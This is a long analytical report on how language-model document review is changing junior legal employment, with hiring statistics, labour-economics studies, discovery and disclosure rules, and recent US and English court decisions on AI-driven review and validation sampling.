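Large American law firms fill most of their entry-level places through summer programmes. Students work at the firm between their second and third years of law school, and most expect a permanent offer afterwards. Firms recruit about a year ahead. The 2025 recruiting round, for example, filled places for summer 2026 (NALP, *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds*, 2026).

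| Class | Firms recruit | Summer programme | Graduates start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | autumn 2025 |
| 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | autumn 2026 |
| 2027 | 2025 | 2026 | autumn 2027 |
| 2028 | 2026 | 2027 | autumn 2028 |

Firms recruited the Class of 2025 when GPT-4 was only a few months old and before Omrani and colleagues had published their test in a live lawsuit. The firms had a simpler reason to cut back, having just competed fiercely for new lawyers in a hiring boom after the pandemic. AI may still have played a part. Partners could have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve, and firms can also make fewer permanent offers at the end of the summer.

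Large firms will probably hire fewer graduates from the next law school class. Summer associate classes in 2025 were the smallest since 2020, and the smallest since 2012 at the largest firms, according to the Law School Admission Council (LSAC). LSAC thinks firms are slowing down after a period of runaway recruiting, and lists AI as one of several uncertainties they face.

Firms also made 85% of their offers before July in 2025, up from 34% in 2024, according to SurePoint's *2026 Law School Hiring Report* (2026). If they kept that timetable in 2026, they chose most of the Class of 2028 before Redgrave published the results of its opioid test in June. NALP will probably publish that class's employment figures in 2029. Graduate hiring is therefore a very slow indicator of how AI affects junior legal work.

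NALP doesn't claim to know the cause. Gray asks whether the decline is "a temporary market correction" or the start of "another structural shift in entry-level hiring", driven partly by generative AI. She notes that law firms also cut back in 2015, when they were adjusting to new technology and to competition from ALSPs. The share of business jobs fell to its lowest level since the Class of 1989, which she sees as a possible sign of structural change.

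The business figures are weak evidence, though. In-house lawyers hold less than a quarter of these jobs, and another quarter have nothing to do with law. Taylor notes that most graduates prefer to work as lawyers when they can, so business employers may have hired fewer graduates partly because more of them had a better offer.

### Hiring people with experience

Most law firms planned to put hiring associates from other firms ahead of hiring graduates through 2027, according to a December 2025 report by the bank Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, cited by Above the Law. Firms were already recruiting more lawyers who worked elsewhere. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) found that this lateral hiring rose 16.4% in 2025 at the 305 firms and offices it covered.

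AI could explain this preference. If software does the first draft or the first reading, a firm needs someone to check it, and a fifth-year associate can do that better than a new graduate. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes this possibility and reports a survey that asked managers how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks were more complex. The survey measured stated intentions rather than actual hiring, but it suggests that a junior who only labels documents is easier to replace than one who handles varied work.

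The lateral hiring figures don't fit the AI explanation very well. Lateral hiring rose 44% at firms with up to 250 lawyers but only 11% at firms with more than 1,000, which can spend the most on AI. Firms also had an unusually large supply of experienced lawyers to hire from, as the number leaving the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission more than tripled in 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Increasingly Favour Experienced Lateral Hires Over Fresh Graduates*. According to the same article, orders to return to the office may have encouraged associates to change firms, and a shared bar exam has made it easier to move between states.

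Estimates of the shift differ so much that a headline based on any one of them deserves little weight. Firm Prospects, which tracks about 4,000 firms, says that new graduates made up 38% of associate hires in 2025, compared with 46% in the two years before. ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says* adds that total associate hiring fell about 5%. Together, these figures imply that graduate hiring fell by more than a fifth in a year (38% × 0.95 is 36%, down from 46%). NALP found a fall of 4.5% across all law firms, and SurePoint found no fall at the top 200.

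Law firms are still adding associates. At 141 American and Canadian firms, 6,335 associates joined in 2025 and 4,442 left, according to the NALP Foundation (2026). The departure rate was 19%, slightly lower than the year before.

LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (May 2026) called MinterEllison the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI was reducing its graduate hiring. A firm knows its own reasons better than outsiders do, but citing AI also makes it look more modern than citing a shortage of clients would.

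### Paralegals

The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that vacancies for British paralegals, who do legal work without being qualified solicitors, have fallen by more than 60% since 2023. The figure comes from Genie AI, a legal technology company, which found that paralegal listings on the job site Adzuna fell 61% from August 2023. Over the latest year, listings fell about 21% on each of Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. The underlying monthly counts don't seem to be public.

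August 2023 may be a bad month to measure from. On Jooble, another job site, British vacancies of all kinds rose by 225% between July and August that year and haven't jumped like that since, according to Workplace Journal's *Job postings fall by over 40% since 2023 following NIC rise*. Adzuna may not have had such a jump, but if its paralegal listings were 50% above normal that August, the fall from the normal level would be about 42% instead of 61%.

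The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. Listings on Adzuna fell 61% overall and 21% in the last year, so they must have halved in the nearly two years before that. They therefore fell faster when the models were much worse. Listings for legal secretaries would fit the AI explanation better, because nearly all of their 41% fall since 2023 came in the latest year.

Entry-level vacancies of all kinds on Adzuna also fell, by 32% between November 2022 and May 2025, according to HRreview's *Entry-level jobs have declined since ChatGPT launch, data shows*. McKinsey found that all British online job adverts fell 31% between 2022 and 2025, and reported that employers were cutting back on jobs that AI was likely to affect (Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025)). Paralegal listings roughly halved over much of that period. AI could explain some of the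 difference, but probably not most of the 61% fall.

Paralegals seem to have done worse than the average worker and about as badly as people starting out in other office jobs. For the latest year, Genie AI compares the 21% drop in paralegal listings with a 7.1% drop in all vacancies, as measured by the Office for National Statistics. But on Adzuna itself, graduate vacancies of all kinds fell 45% in the year to July 2026, as The London Economic reported. *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, by LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit, used LinkedIn data and found that entry-level hiring was falling broadly in line with the rest of the market, which was down 14%. The occupations with the steepest falls mostly involve processing information, such as accounting (29%) and software engineering (27%).

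Genie AI contrasts the paralegals with solicitors, whose number in England and Wales rose 3.1% to a record 176,440 in April 2026. The profession isn't shrinking, but this increase doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Most of those solicitors qualified years ago, so their total number changes much more slowly than the number of new vacancies.

Official US data show no slump in legal employment as a whole. FindLaw reports that employment in legal services rose 1.8% in the year to July 2026, from 1.2235 million to 1.2452 million. The monthly payroll figures behind this don't separate paralegals from lawyers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* counted 366,200 paralegal jobs in 2023 and projected growth of just 1% over ten years, but a projection isn't evidence of what has happened since. A 5% loss would be about 18,000 jobs, which growth elsewhere in the industry could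 easily offset.

### Contract attorneys and offshore reviewers

Data is worst for the workers most exposed to language-model review. There seems to be no regular public count of contract attorneys who review documents in the United States, or of reviewers in India and the Philippines. There is also no good data series on their pay, job adverts or layoffs.

American employment statistics leave out offshore reviewers and may count contract attorneys under the staffing industry instead of legal services. NALP's data cover graduates ten months after law school, but contract attorneys can be any age. The known headcounts for Pangea3 and UnitedLex predate ChatGPT.

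Their work can also disappear without any layoffs. An outsourcer hires contract attorneys for a project, and when the project ends, they wait for the next one. Morae would normally have needed three or four contract attorneys for its one-week review, but it didn't hire them, so there was nobody to lay off. In JND's contract dispute, software replaced reading that would have taken about two people a year, and that lost work would not have appeared in employment statistics either.

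In the opioid example, the language model cut total human hours by 82%. If clients used such software in a fifth of their reviews, with the same savings and no change in the number of documents, human hours would fall by about 16%. They would fall by 41% if clients used it in half. Nobody knows what share of reviews actually use it. First-level reviewers' hours would fall by more than these averages, because more senior readers do much of the remaining work. Even a 16% fall would be about twice the percentage fall in graduate hiring at large law firms, which has received far more attention.

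Pay is only weak evidence of AI's effect on these jobs. ComplexDiscovery's survey gives a rate of $25 to $40 an hour for remote reviewers, but that is what clients pay, so the reviewers receive less. More than a decade ago, David Lola earned $25 an hour and William Henig earned $35, so many reviewers today may earn no more in dollars than they did, and quite a bit less after inflation. The comparison is rough because remote workers can live in cheaper places and over a third of respondents gave higher rates. Most of that stagnation also came before language models, and outsourcing, older classifiers and an ample supply of lawyers could all have held pay down.

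Only 57% of law school's Class of 2011 found full-time, long-term jobs as lawyers, which left many graduates looking for whatever legal work they could get. That figure rose to 83.9% for the Class of 2025, while jobs that were both part-time and temporary fell to 0.6%, the lowest share on record. A decline in the number of contract attorneys would be hard to interpret even if someone measured it, because some would have left for better jobs.

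A useful measure would be the hours that agencies and outsourcers bill the same clients for first-level review each quarter. These suppliers have the records but little reason to publish them, especially if the hours are falling.

### The wider argument about young workers

Economists have much better data on young workers in general, and they still disagree about AI's effect on them. The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 across occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower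 than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it affected jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks or written procedures. First-level document review fits this description closely, because reviewers apply a written protocol to one document after another.

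But the 19% doesn't necessarily apply to junior lawyers. Americans usually need seven years of university to become lawyers, so few lawyers start work before 25, although many paralegals do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds only muted signs of a similar pattern among older workers up to age 34.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several problems with them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies or account for remote work and higher interest rates, so those factors alone don't seem to explain it.

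Other researchers reach different conclusions from similar facts, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises several of their studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't. Lambert and Schindler also found that juniors' share of hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but thought remote work could explain it. A manager may be less willing to hire a beginner who has to learn the job from home.

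A Danish study is unusually informative because it includes legal professionals and identifies who used AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users fared the same as non-users, and the results rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

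This is strong evidence against large early effects on ordinary salaried staff, but weaker evidence about outsourced reviewers. The data end in December 2024, and the study measures job losses at the workplace that uses AI. If a law firm uses a language model and stops buying review from an outsourcer, the law firm's headcount stays the same and the outsourcer's falls, possibly in another country. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which a salaried associate can do but a contract attorney hired for a single review usually can't.

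Jobs can also change without disappearing. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. From late 2023, employers asked for less of the work that AI can speed up. About 52% of this change came from advertising different jobs, and 39% came from rewriting the tasks within the same kind of job. Both contributed to the change among junior jobs. A law firm might therefore hire as many associates as before but give them much less document review, and its headcount wouldn't show the difference.

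### What "no effect" can hide

Several studies of the whole American labour market find little or no effect from AI. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale report that the mix of occupations remained broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This makes mass unemployment from AI during that period very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out serious losses in a small occupation.

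Null results on employment may not rule out substantial job losses even in larger occupations. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans used AI for only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their time. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic changes.

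Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. Their best estimate is that exposed occupations did about 1% better, but the margin of error runs from 5% worse to 8% better. They then compared the worst case with the amount of time that AI saves. In their model,

fall in log employment = q × share of working hours spent using AI

where q measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. People saved about 0.36 hours for every hour they used AI, so q would be 0.36 if employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved. The data allow q to be as high as 0.39.

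Suppose workers in an occupation use AI for 20% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 7% (0.36 × 20%). The data can't rule out a fall of up to about 7.5%, so a result described as "no effect" is compatible both with no job losses and with employers cutting as many jobs as the time savings would allow.

The difference between 0.36 and 0.39 is small, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. They also have to assume that exposure scores reflect how much people use AI. But whatever the exact numbers, a survey of the whole workforce is a poor tool for finding effects on a tiny part of it.

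National surveys are particularly likely to miss job losses in document review, where AI use is concentrated in certain projects. A contract attorney on one project might lose all her hours while an attorney on another loses none, and a national survey would group both with judges, prosecutors and corporate lawyers whose jobs haven't changed much.

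## What must a lawyer check when review is delegated?

A lawyer can hand nearly all the reading in a document review to an outsourcer or to software, but remains responsible for the result. American and English rules require lawyers to supervise the work, protect the client's secrets and search reasonably for what the other side is entitled to see, but don't require a person to read every document. In 2026 an American judge let LinkedIn continue a review in which a language model decided which documents were responsive and people checked only samples.

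### What the signature promises

In American federal courts, paragraph (g) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires a lawyer on the case to sign every response to a request for documents. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after "a reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome.

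The rule is stricter about the basic information that each side must disclose without being asked, which has to be "complete and correct". It doesn't use those words for responses to requests, so a lawyer who signs a response based on a review with 80% recall hasn't certified anything false, as long as the search was reasonable.

If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both, for example by making them pay the other side's costs. This sanctions provision doesn't mention outsourcers or software companies, so a law firm that wants its outsourcer to share the cost of a bad review has to put that in the contract.

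When people don't read most of the documents, the reasonable inquiry consists mainly of writing the prompt, checking samples and keeping records, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. A lawyer who can't explain those steps will struggle to defend the signature, as would one who couldn't explain how an outsourcer had briefed and checked its reviewers.

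### Supervising an outsourcer or a model

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model ethics rules that states adapt. Two of these rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and nonlawyers they supervise behave as the profession requires. *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) applied these rules to outsourcing. It found nothing unethical about sending work abroad, but it gave lawyers a long list of things to consider checking, including how the provider disposes of its waste paper.

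In 2012 the ABA revised its guidance on outsourcing. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reports that the association called the changes "neither an endorsement nor a rejection" of the practice. The ABA also changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the heading of the rule on non-lawyers, which makes the rule easier to apply to software. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, deals with generative AI directly.

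| What the lawyer should ask | About an outsourcer | About a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do the work? | References, the reviewers' training, perhaps a visit | What the tool can't do, and how it performs on a sample |
| Are the files safe? | Premises, network, and whether local authorities could seize documents | Whether the vendor keeps the data or trains models on it |
| Could secrets reach others? | Whether the provider also works for the opponent | Whether the tool learns from one client's files and reuses them |
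| Must the client agree? | Yes, in a typical outsourcing arrangement | Yes, if the tool learns from what lawyers enter |
| What can the firm charge? | A reasonable fee, or cost plus overhead if billed as an expense | The hours actually worked, plus the tool's cost if billed as an expense |

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all herself if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. This is probably the ABA's clearest statement that sampling can replace a full reading, and it concerns the kind of contract work that outsourcers sell.

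Under the 2008 opinion, a firm ordinarily needn't tell the client about a temporary lawyer who works under close supervision in the firm's own office, because that lawyer is much like an employee. The firm has less control over a reviewer who works for an outside company, so the client must give informed consent before that reviewer sees confidential information. A firm that replaces such a company with software on its own system may therefore need fewer permissions from clients.

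Fee rules also affect whether a firm uses people or a model. A firm can bill a contract lawyer's work as its own legal service and add a surcharge, provided the total is reasonable. Under Opinion 512, a firm that bills by the hour can charge only for the time it spent. If a review takes 18 hours with a model instead of 1,123 with a team, the firm can bill only 18. The rule protects clients, but it also gives such a firm a reason to keep using people.

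### When a privileged email slips through

Suppose the pump manufacturer accidentally hands over an email in which an engineer asks Dana, the head lawyer, for advice about the leak. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, the email normally stays privileged only if the manufacturer took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. The two sides could argue for weeks about whether relying on software was reasonable.

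A judge can avoid that argument by ordering, under part (d) of the rule, that disclosure in the case doesn't waive the privilege there or in any other federal or state proceeding. Such an order makes privilege review by software less risky, and it applies equally to mistakes by contract attorneys.

But the customer's lawyers may already have read the email, and a court order can't make them forget it. The manufacturer's lawyers also still owe their client a duty of confidentiality. According to Arnold & Porter, the supervising lawyer's responsibility includes having a person check the model's privilege labels, and the lawyer needs a working understanding of the tool.

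### If a machine could do it, is it legal work?

David Lola's overtime claim against Skadden depended on whether his $25-an-hour review work counted as practising law. The appeals court reasoned that practising law requires at least some independent legal judgment, and Lola said he had used none. At that stage the court had to assume his account was true, so it let the claim go ahead.

If Lola had won, he would have earned $1,375 for a 50-hour week instead of $1,250, because the last ten hours would have paid time and a half. This kind of human review would have cost 10% more, making machine review more attractive.

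The reasoning also weakens a possible legal defence of reviewers' jobs. If mechanical review isn't the practice of law, state bans on unlicensed practice don't protect reviewers from being replaced by software. Those bans already offered little protection under the 2008 ABA opinion, since someone without a local licence can ordinarily work for a lawyer who has one and who remains responsible.

Taken literally, the remark about tasks that a machine could perform entirely would cover more work every year. In 2015 it brought to mind keyword sorting. Language models now apply a written protocol and give reasons, which is close to the work William Henig did. He lost his own overtime claim because that work involved too much judgment, and a judge probably wouldn't conclude that it had stopped being legal work because software improved. The remark also rested on a point that both sides had conceded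 at the hearing, and the order doesn't bind later courts. The case then settled, so nobody ever tested Lola's description of his job.

### How courts accepted the older software

Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, first approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Three years later he called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let the side producing documents use TAR if it wants to. In 2016, in *Hyles v. City of New York*, he refused to force the city to use TAR, because the producing side chooses the method, whether that is software or human readers.

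Judges agreed much less about how much the other side may know. Peck noted in 2015 that decisions were split where the parties hadn't agreed on transparency, and they remain split.

Language models raised the question again. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, from January 2026, said that courts had yet to address whether generative AI could make final decisions about responsiveness, and predicted a cautious year. The parties in a discrimination case against Tesla had already agreed on a protocol that allowed generative AI "as a substitute for attorney responsiveness review", according to Hogan Lovells' *Generative AI in UK disclosure*. The protocol required them to try to agree on the tool and on a statistically sound way of measuring recall. The judge approved it without having to settle a dispute.

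### LinkedIn's 204,444 documents

The first real dispute came six months later. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium are suing the company for allegedly monopolising professional social networking. In May 2026 LinkedIn gave them the 25 search strings it would use to narrow the files of 19 employees, and disclosed that Relativity's aiR Review would filter the remaining 204,444 documents. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn said the software would make the final decisions about responsiveness and people would check samples from each category.

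The subscribers wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run the software on all 19 employees' complete files. They also wanted its error figures, including the elusion estimate and the number of people checking the results. Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests in an order signed on 30 June, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). The subscribers hadn't shown that any search string was too narrow, and two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. LinkedIn didn't have to disclose the error figures because the case's order on electronic documents required it only to say that it was using TAR, and Beeler counted aiR as a form of TAR. To get more, the subscribers would have had to point to a specific gap in what LinkedIn produced.

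In an analysis for DLA Piper (2026), Peck, who has since retired as a judge, and his colleague Reema Holz call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for the final call on responsiveness. That is generous because, as Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, the subscribers never challenged the software's final say, so the judge didn't rule on it. Still, neither the opponent nor the judge asked for people to read the whole set, which would have taken about 4,090 hours at 50 documents an hour.

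New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) argues that sampling and validation, rather than the tool itself, made the review defensible. But the judge accepted a description of those checks without seeing their results. Only LinkedIn has the rejected documents, so the subscribers can't check what is missing. Elusion figures might not have helped them much, because the human team in the opioid test passed its own elusion test despite missing about a third of the responsive documents.

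### What others had to reveal

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more access in its case against Uber. Uber's reviewers were training an older kind of classifier and had marked only about 10% of documents as responsive. The FTC suspected that their standard was too narrow. Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive in the first training set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026).

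Uber objected that the sample would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that by this logic the responsive documents would reveal it too, and no one would ever have to produce anything. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, mainly because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away. The FTC's solution wouldn't work directly against LinkedIn, since aiR has no training set to sample. An opponent would have to ask instead for the prompt or for some of the documents the software rejected.

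The following week, authors who accuse the chip company Cerebras of training language models on pirated books agreed with the company on much stricter terms, summarised in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). A side that uses AI for review must disclose the model and all its prompts, and send any change to a prompt within three business days. It must also check a sample of the rejected documents large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points.

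Kelly Twigger, a lawyer and podcaster, adds in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that people must confirm every privilege decision and check for hallucinations. If more than 3% of the rejected documents are responsive, the two sides must meet and the producing side must correct the problem. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the opioid team's rate was also about 3%. The requirement to report recall is more useful.

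| Case | Who set the terms | What the producing side had to do |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC v. Tesla, 2025 | The parties | Try to agree on the tool and on how to measure recall |
| Schulte v. LinkedIn, June 2026 | Existing order, applied by the judge | Disclose that it was using TAR |
| FTC v. Uber, July 2026 | The judge, over Uber's objection | Hand over 300 non-responsive training documents |
| James v. Cerebras, July 2026 | The parties | Disclose prompts, model and test results, and have people confirm privilege decisions |

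Twigger responded to the Cerebras terms with "I would never agree to any of this". She suspects the company's lawyers accepted the terms because some of them also represent OpenAI in similar lawsuits, where fighting over each disclosure was expensive and OpenAI usually lost. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) compares the case with LinkedIn's and advises lawyers who want error figures to negotiate for them at the start.

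Some courts now force that negotiation. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in its *ESI Protocol Order* (2026), gave the parties in a class action 50 days after their first responses to agree on a protocol for TAR or AI, or file competing briefs of up to ten pages a side. The order also requires a party to produce any responsive document it already knows about, even if its search method missed it. A lawyer who remembers the Bluebird email can't leave it out just because the software scored it as irrelevant.

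All four cases in the table come from the federal court in Northern California, which handles many disputes between technology companies and well-funded opponents. Judges elsewhere may be stricter or more relaxed.

### Are prompts secret?

Lawyers' instructions to human reviewers are usually protected as work product (material prepared for litigation). A prompt often contains the same instructions, so Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to label it as work product, though they are unsure whether courts will agree. The opposing argument is that a prompt works like a list of search terms, which the two sides routinely exchange.

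In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered an environmental group to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). The group objected, saying among other things that the prompts didn't exist, and the district court suspended the order while it considered the objection. Experts generally have to explain their methods to the other side, so the order is weak evidence that lawyers would have to disclose the prompts they write for a review.

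The outcome matters to outsourcers because a good prompt is one of the few things they can reuse. If courts make clients hand over prompts, an outsourcer's competitors may learn from them. Under the Cerebras protocol's compromise, a party can withhold a proprietary prompt but must let the other side's lawyers inspect it.

### England and Wales

English lawyers call discovery "disclosure". In the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases, Practice Direction 57AD requires the two sides to discuss early how they will search for and review documents. It defines TAR as "all forms of document review" that technology carries out or assists, which is broad enough to include language models. If there are more than 50,000 documents, the parties must consider using TAR and should explain any decision not to.

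The High Court first approved predictive coding, an older form of TAR, in 2016, and later that year ordered its use over one side's objection. Peck was not willing to go that far in New York. In *Using AI in Disclosure*, a roundtable by Campbell, Heinrichs and colleagues, Dan Heinrichs of the review company Sky Discovery describes a case in which the other side refused to use continuous active learning and asked for more time to read everything by hand. The court preferred the software and refused the extension.

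As of March 2026, nobody on the panel knew of an English case that had required a judge to approve generative AI for disclosure. The Competition Appeal Tribunal came close in December 2025, in a case against Meta. The claimant argued that AI would make disclosure much cheaper, and Meta argued that the request was too burdensome. The tribunal left the choice of method to a named solicitor with overall responsibility. Hogan Lovells report that it refused to dismiss AI-assisted review as experimental where the software supports human reviewers and people sign off the results, which is a smaller role than LinkedIn's software had.

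After lawyers filed documents with invented citations, the English High Court made clear in 2025 that using AI output without checking it would be negligent. Those cases concerned legal arguments rather than disclosure, and checking one citation is much easier than checking 200,000 document labels. But a court would probably still have little sympathy for a solicitor who relied on a review tool without testing it.

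A judge-led group is now reviewing the practice direction. Its survey asked whether TAR or AI should be mandatory above a certain volume of documents. If either becomes mandatory, English rules will limit human reading instead of protecting it.

### Does liability protect reviewers' jobs?

Someone has to answer for a review, and a court can't sanction a language model. Hogan Lovells therefore argue that AI can't replace the lawyer as the accountable decision-maker. This is a good reason to keep lawyers, but a poor one to keep large teams of first-level reviewers, who don't sign anything and aren't mentioned in the certification rules.

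The Cerebras protocol is the most demanding of these, so it gives a generous estimate of how much work people will keep because of liability. Its margin of error requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. Reading the sample would take 48 hours, or about 1% of the time needed to read a full set the size of LinkedIn's. People would also have to confirm the privilege decisions, which could take far longer. Outsourcers with good privilege reviewers could sell that work.

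A client that insists on having people read every document may find it harder to persuade a judge that a disclosure request is too expensive. In a 2025 case in Bermuda, one side claimed that its disclosure would take more than 400,000 hours and cost $100 million. The court called relying on manual-review costs in this way "not realistic" in modern commercial litigation.

Lawyers' fear of liability may preserve more jobs than the rules require. Andrew Moir of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in the roundtable that some clients still ban their suppliers from using generative AI, though lawyers can often negotiate exceptions. A partner who has never used the software may also feel safer with a team of human reviewers, because courts have accepted such teams for decades. That caution will probably fade as more reviews like LinkedIn's end without sanctions, but one large sanction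 for a failed machine review could revive it.

Liability protects against poor review more strongly in due diligence than in litigation. A litigant only has to search reasonably, and can argue that a better search would have cost too much. If a buyer overpays for a company because the buyer's lawyers missed a clause, the buyer may sue them for the loss, and the lawyers will find it hard to argue that reading the contract would have been too expensive.

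## Which jobs move to supervision, and how will people learn them?

A machine review still needs people to write the prompt, decide the hard documents, check the result and defend it. A client that once needed 24 first-level reviewers might need about five people for this work, and some of those jobs existed before. People tend to supervise software badly when they are in a hurry and can see its answer before forming their own. Legal engineer is a new job, but there are fewer known hires than there are people on two ordinary review teams. It is less clear how juniors will learn to supervise, though they probably learned less from labelling emails than many lawyers think.

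### The work that remains

The table lists what people do around a machine review. The hours come from JND's contract dispute with 197,010 documents, except for the privilege work, which comes from Arnold & Porter's antitrust case. The borderline share comes from the 1,600-document test by Keeling and colleagues.

| Work | Who does it | How much there was |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the protocol into a prompt | A lawyer on the case, with a review manager or legal engineer | 15.5 hours, including the first call |
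| Judging borderline documents | An associate, senior contract attorney or LPO team leader | 23% of the documents |
| Deciding privilege | A lawyer who knows the client and its advisers | Nearly two weeks to sort out who was on whose side, plus the checking |
| Sampling and validation | A subject expert who reads, and a review manager who draws the sample | 18 hours for 1,000 documents |
| Explaining the method | A senior lawyer on the case | 3.5 hours to report the results, and far more if the other side objects |

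Review managers are well placed to write prompts because they have spent years learning how reviewers misunderstand a protocol, and a model can make similar mistakes. Borderline documents need someone who knows the dispute, usually a team leader rather than a new reviewer. Only one person is needed to explain the method, but a judge must find that person credible.

*A Sprint to the Finish*, by the software company Everlaw, shows how managers calculate the size of a first-level review team. At 60 documents an hour, 150,000 documents take 2,500 hours to review. If each reviewer works 35 hours a week, the team needs 24 reviewers to finish in three weeks.

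If JND's proportions held for those 150,000 documents, the prompt, the sample and the report would take one person about a week. The software would flag about 24,500 documents, which four people could read in three weeks. Files the tool can't handle would take another 63 hours. The client would need about five people instead of 24 for the three weeks, or one person if it checked only samples of the flagged documents. The number of new jobs is lower still, because a human review also has second-level readers, a manager and someone who answers to the court.

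### What a sample can tell

In the opioid test, 73 of the 1,000 documents in the expert's sample were responsive. The language-model tool found 64 of these (88%), but its true recall could easily be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. Only the 73 responsive documents help estimate recall, and the expert has to read all 1,000 to find them.

A rough formula gives the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level:

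margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ responsive documents in the sample)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many responsive documents, and so about four times the sample, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of responsive documents. The table assumes a recall of 88% and an expert who reads 50 documents an hour.

| Richness | Documents sampled | Responsive among them | Margin for recall | Expert's hours |
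|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 1,000 | 73 | ±7.5 points | 20 |
| 7.3% | 4,000 | 292 | ±3.7 points | 80 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | about ±20 points | 20 |
| 1% | 7,300 | 73 | ±7.5 points | 146 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 385 | ±3.2 points | 770 |

(The formula is crude for small samples, and the real range is lopsided, which is why the opioid range isn't centred on 88%.)

The last row comes from *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), which gives 385 as the number of relevant documents needed for a margin of five points in the worst case, when recall is near 50%. At 1% richness, the sample would be almost as large as the whole opioid collection, so nobody would review one for a case of that size. Even the 7,300-document sample would cost about $44,000 at $300 an hour, roughly the earlier estimate for the entire machine review of the opioid documents.

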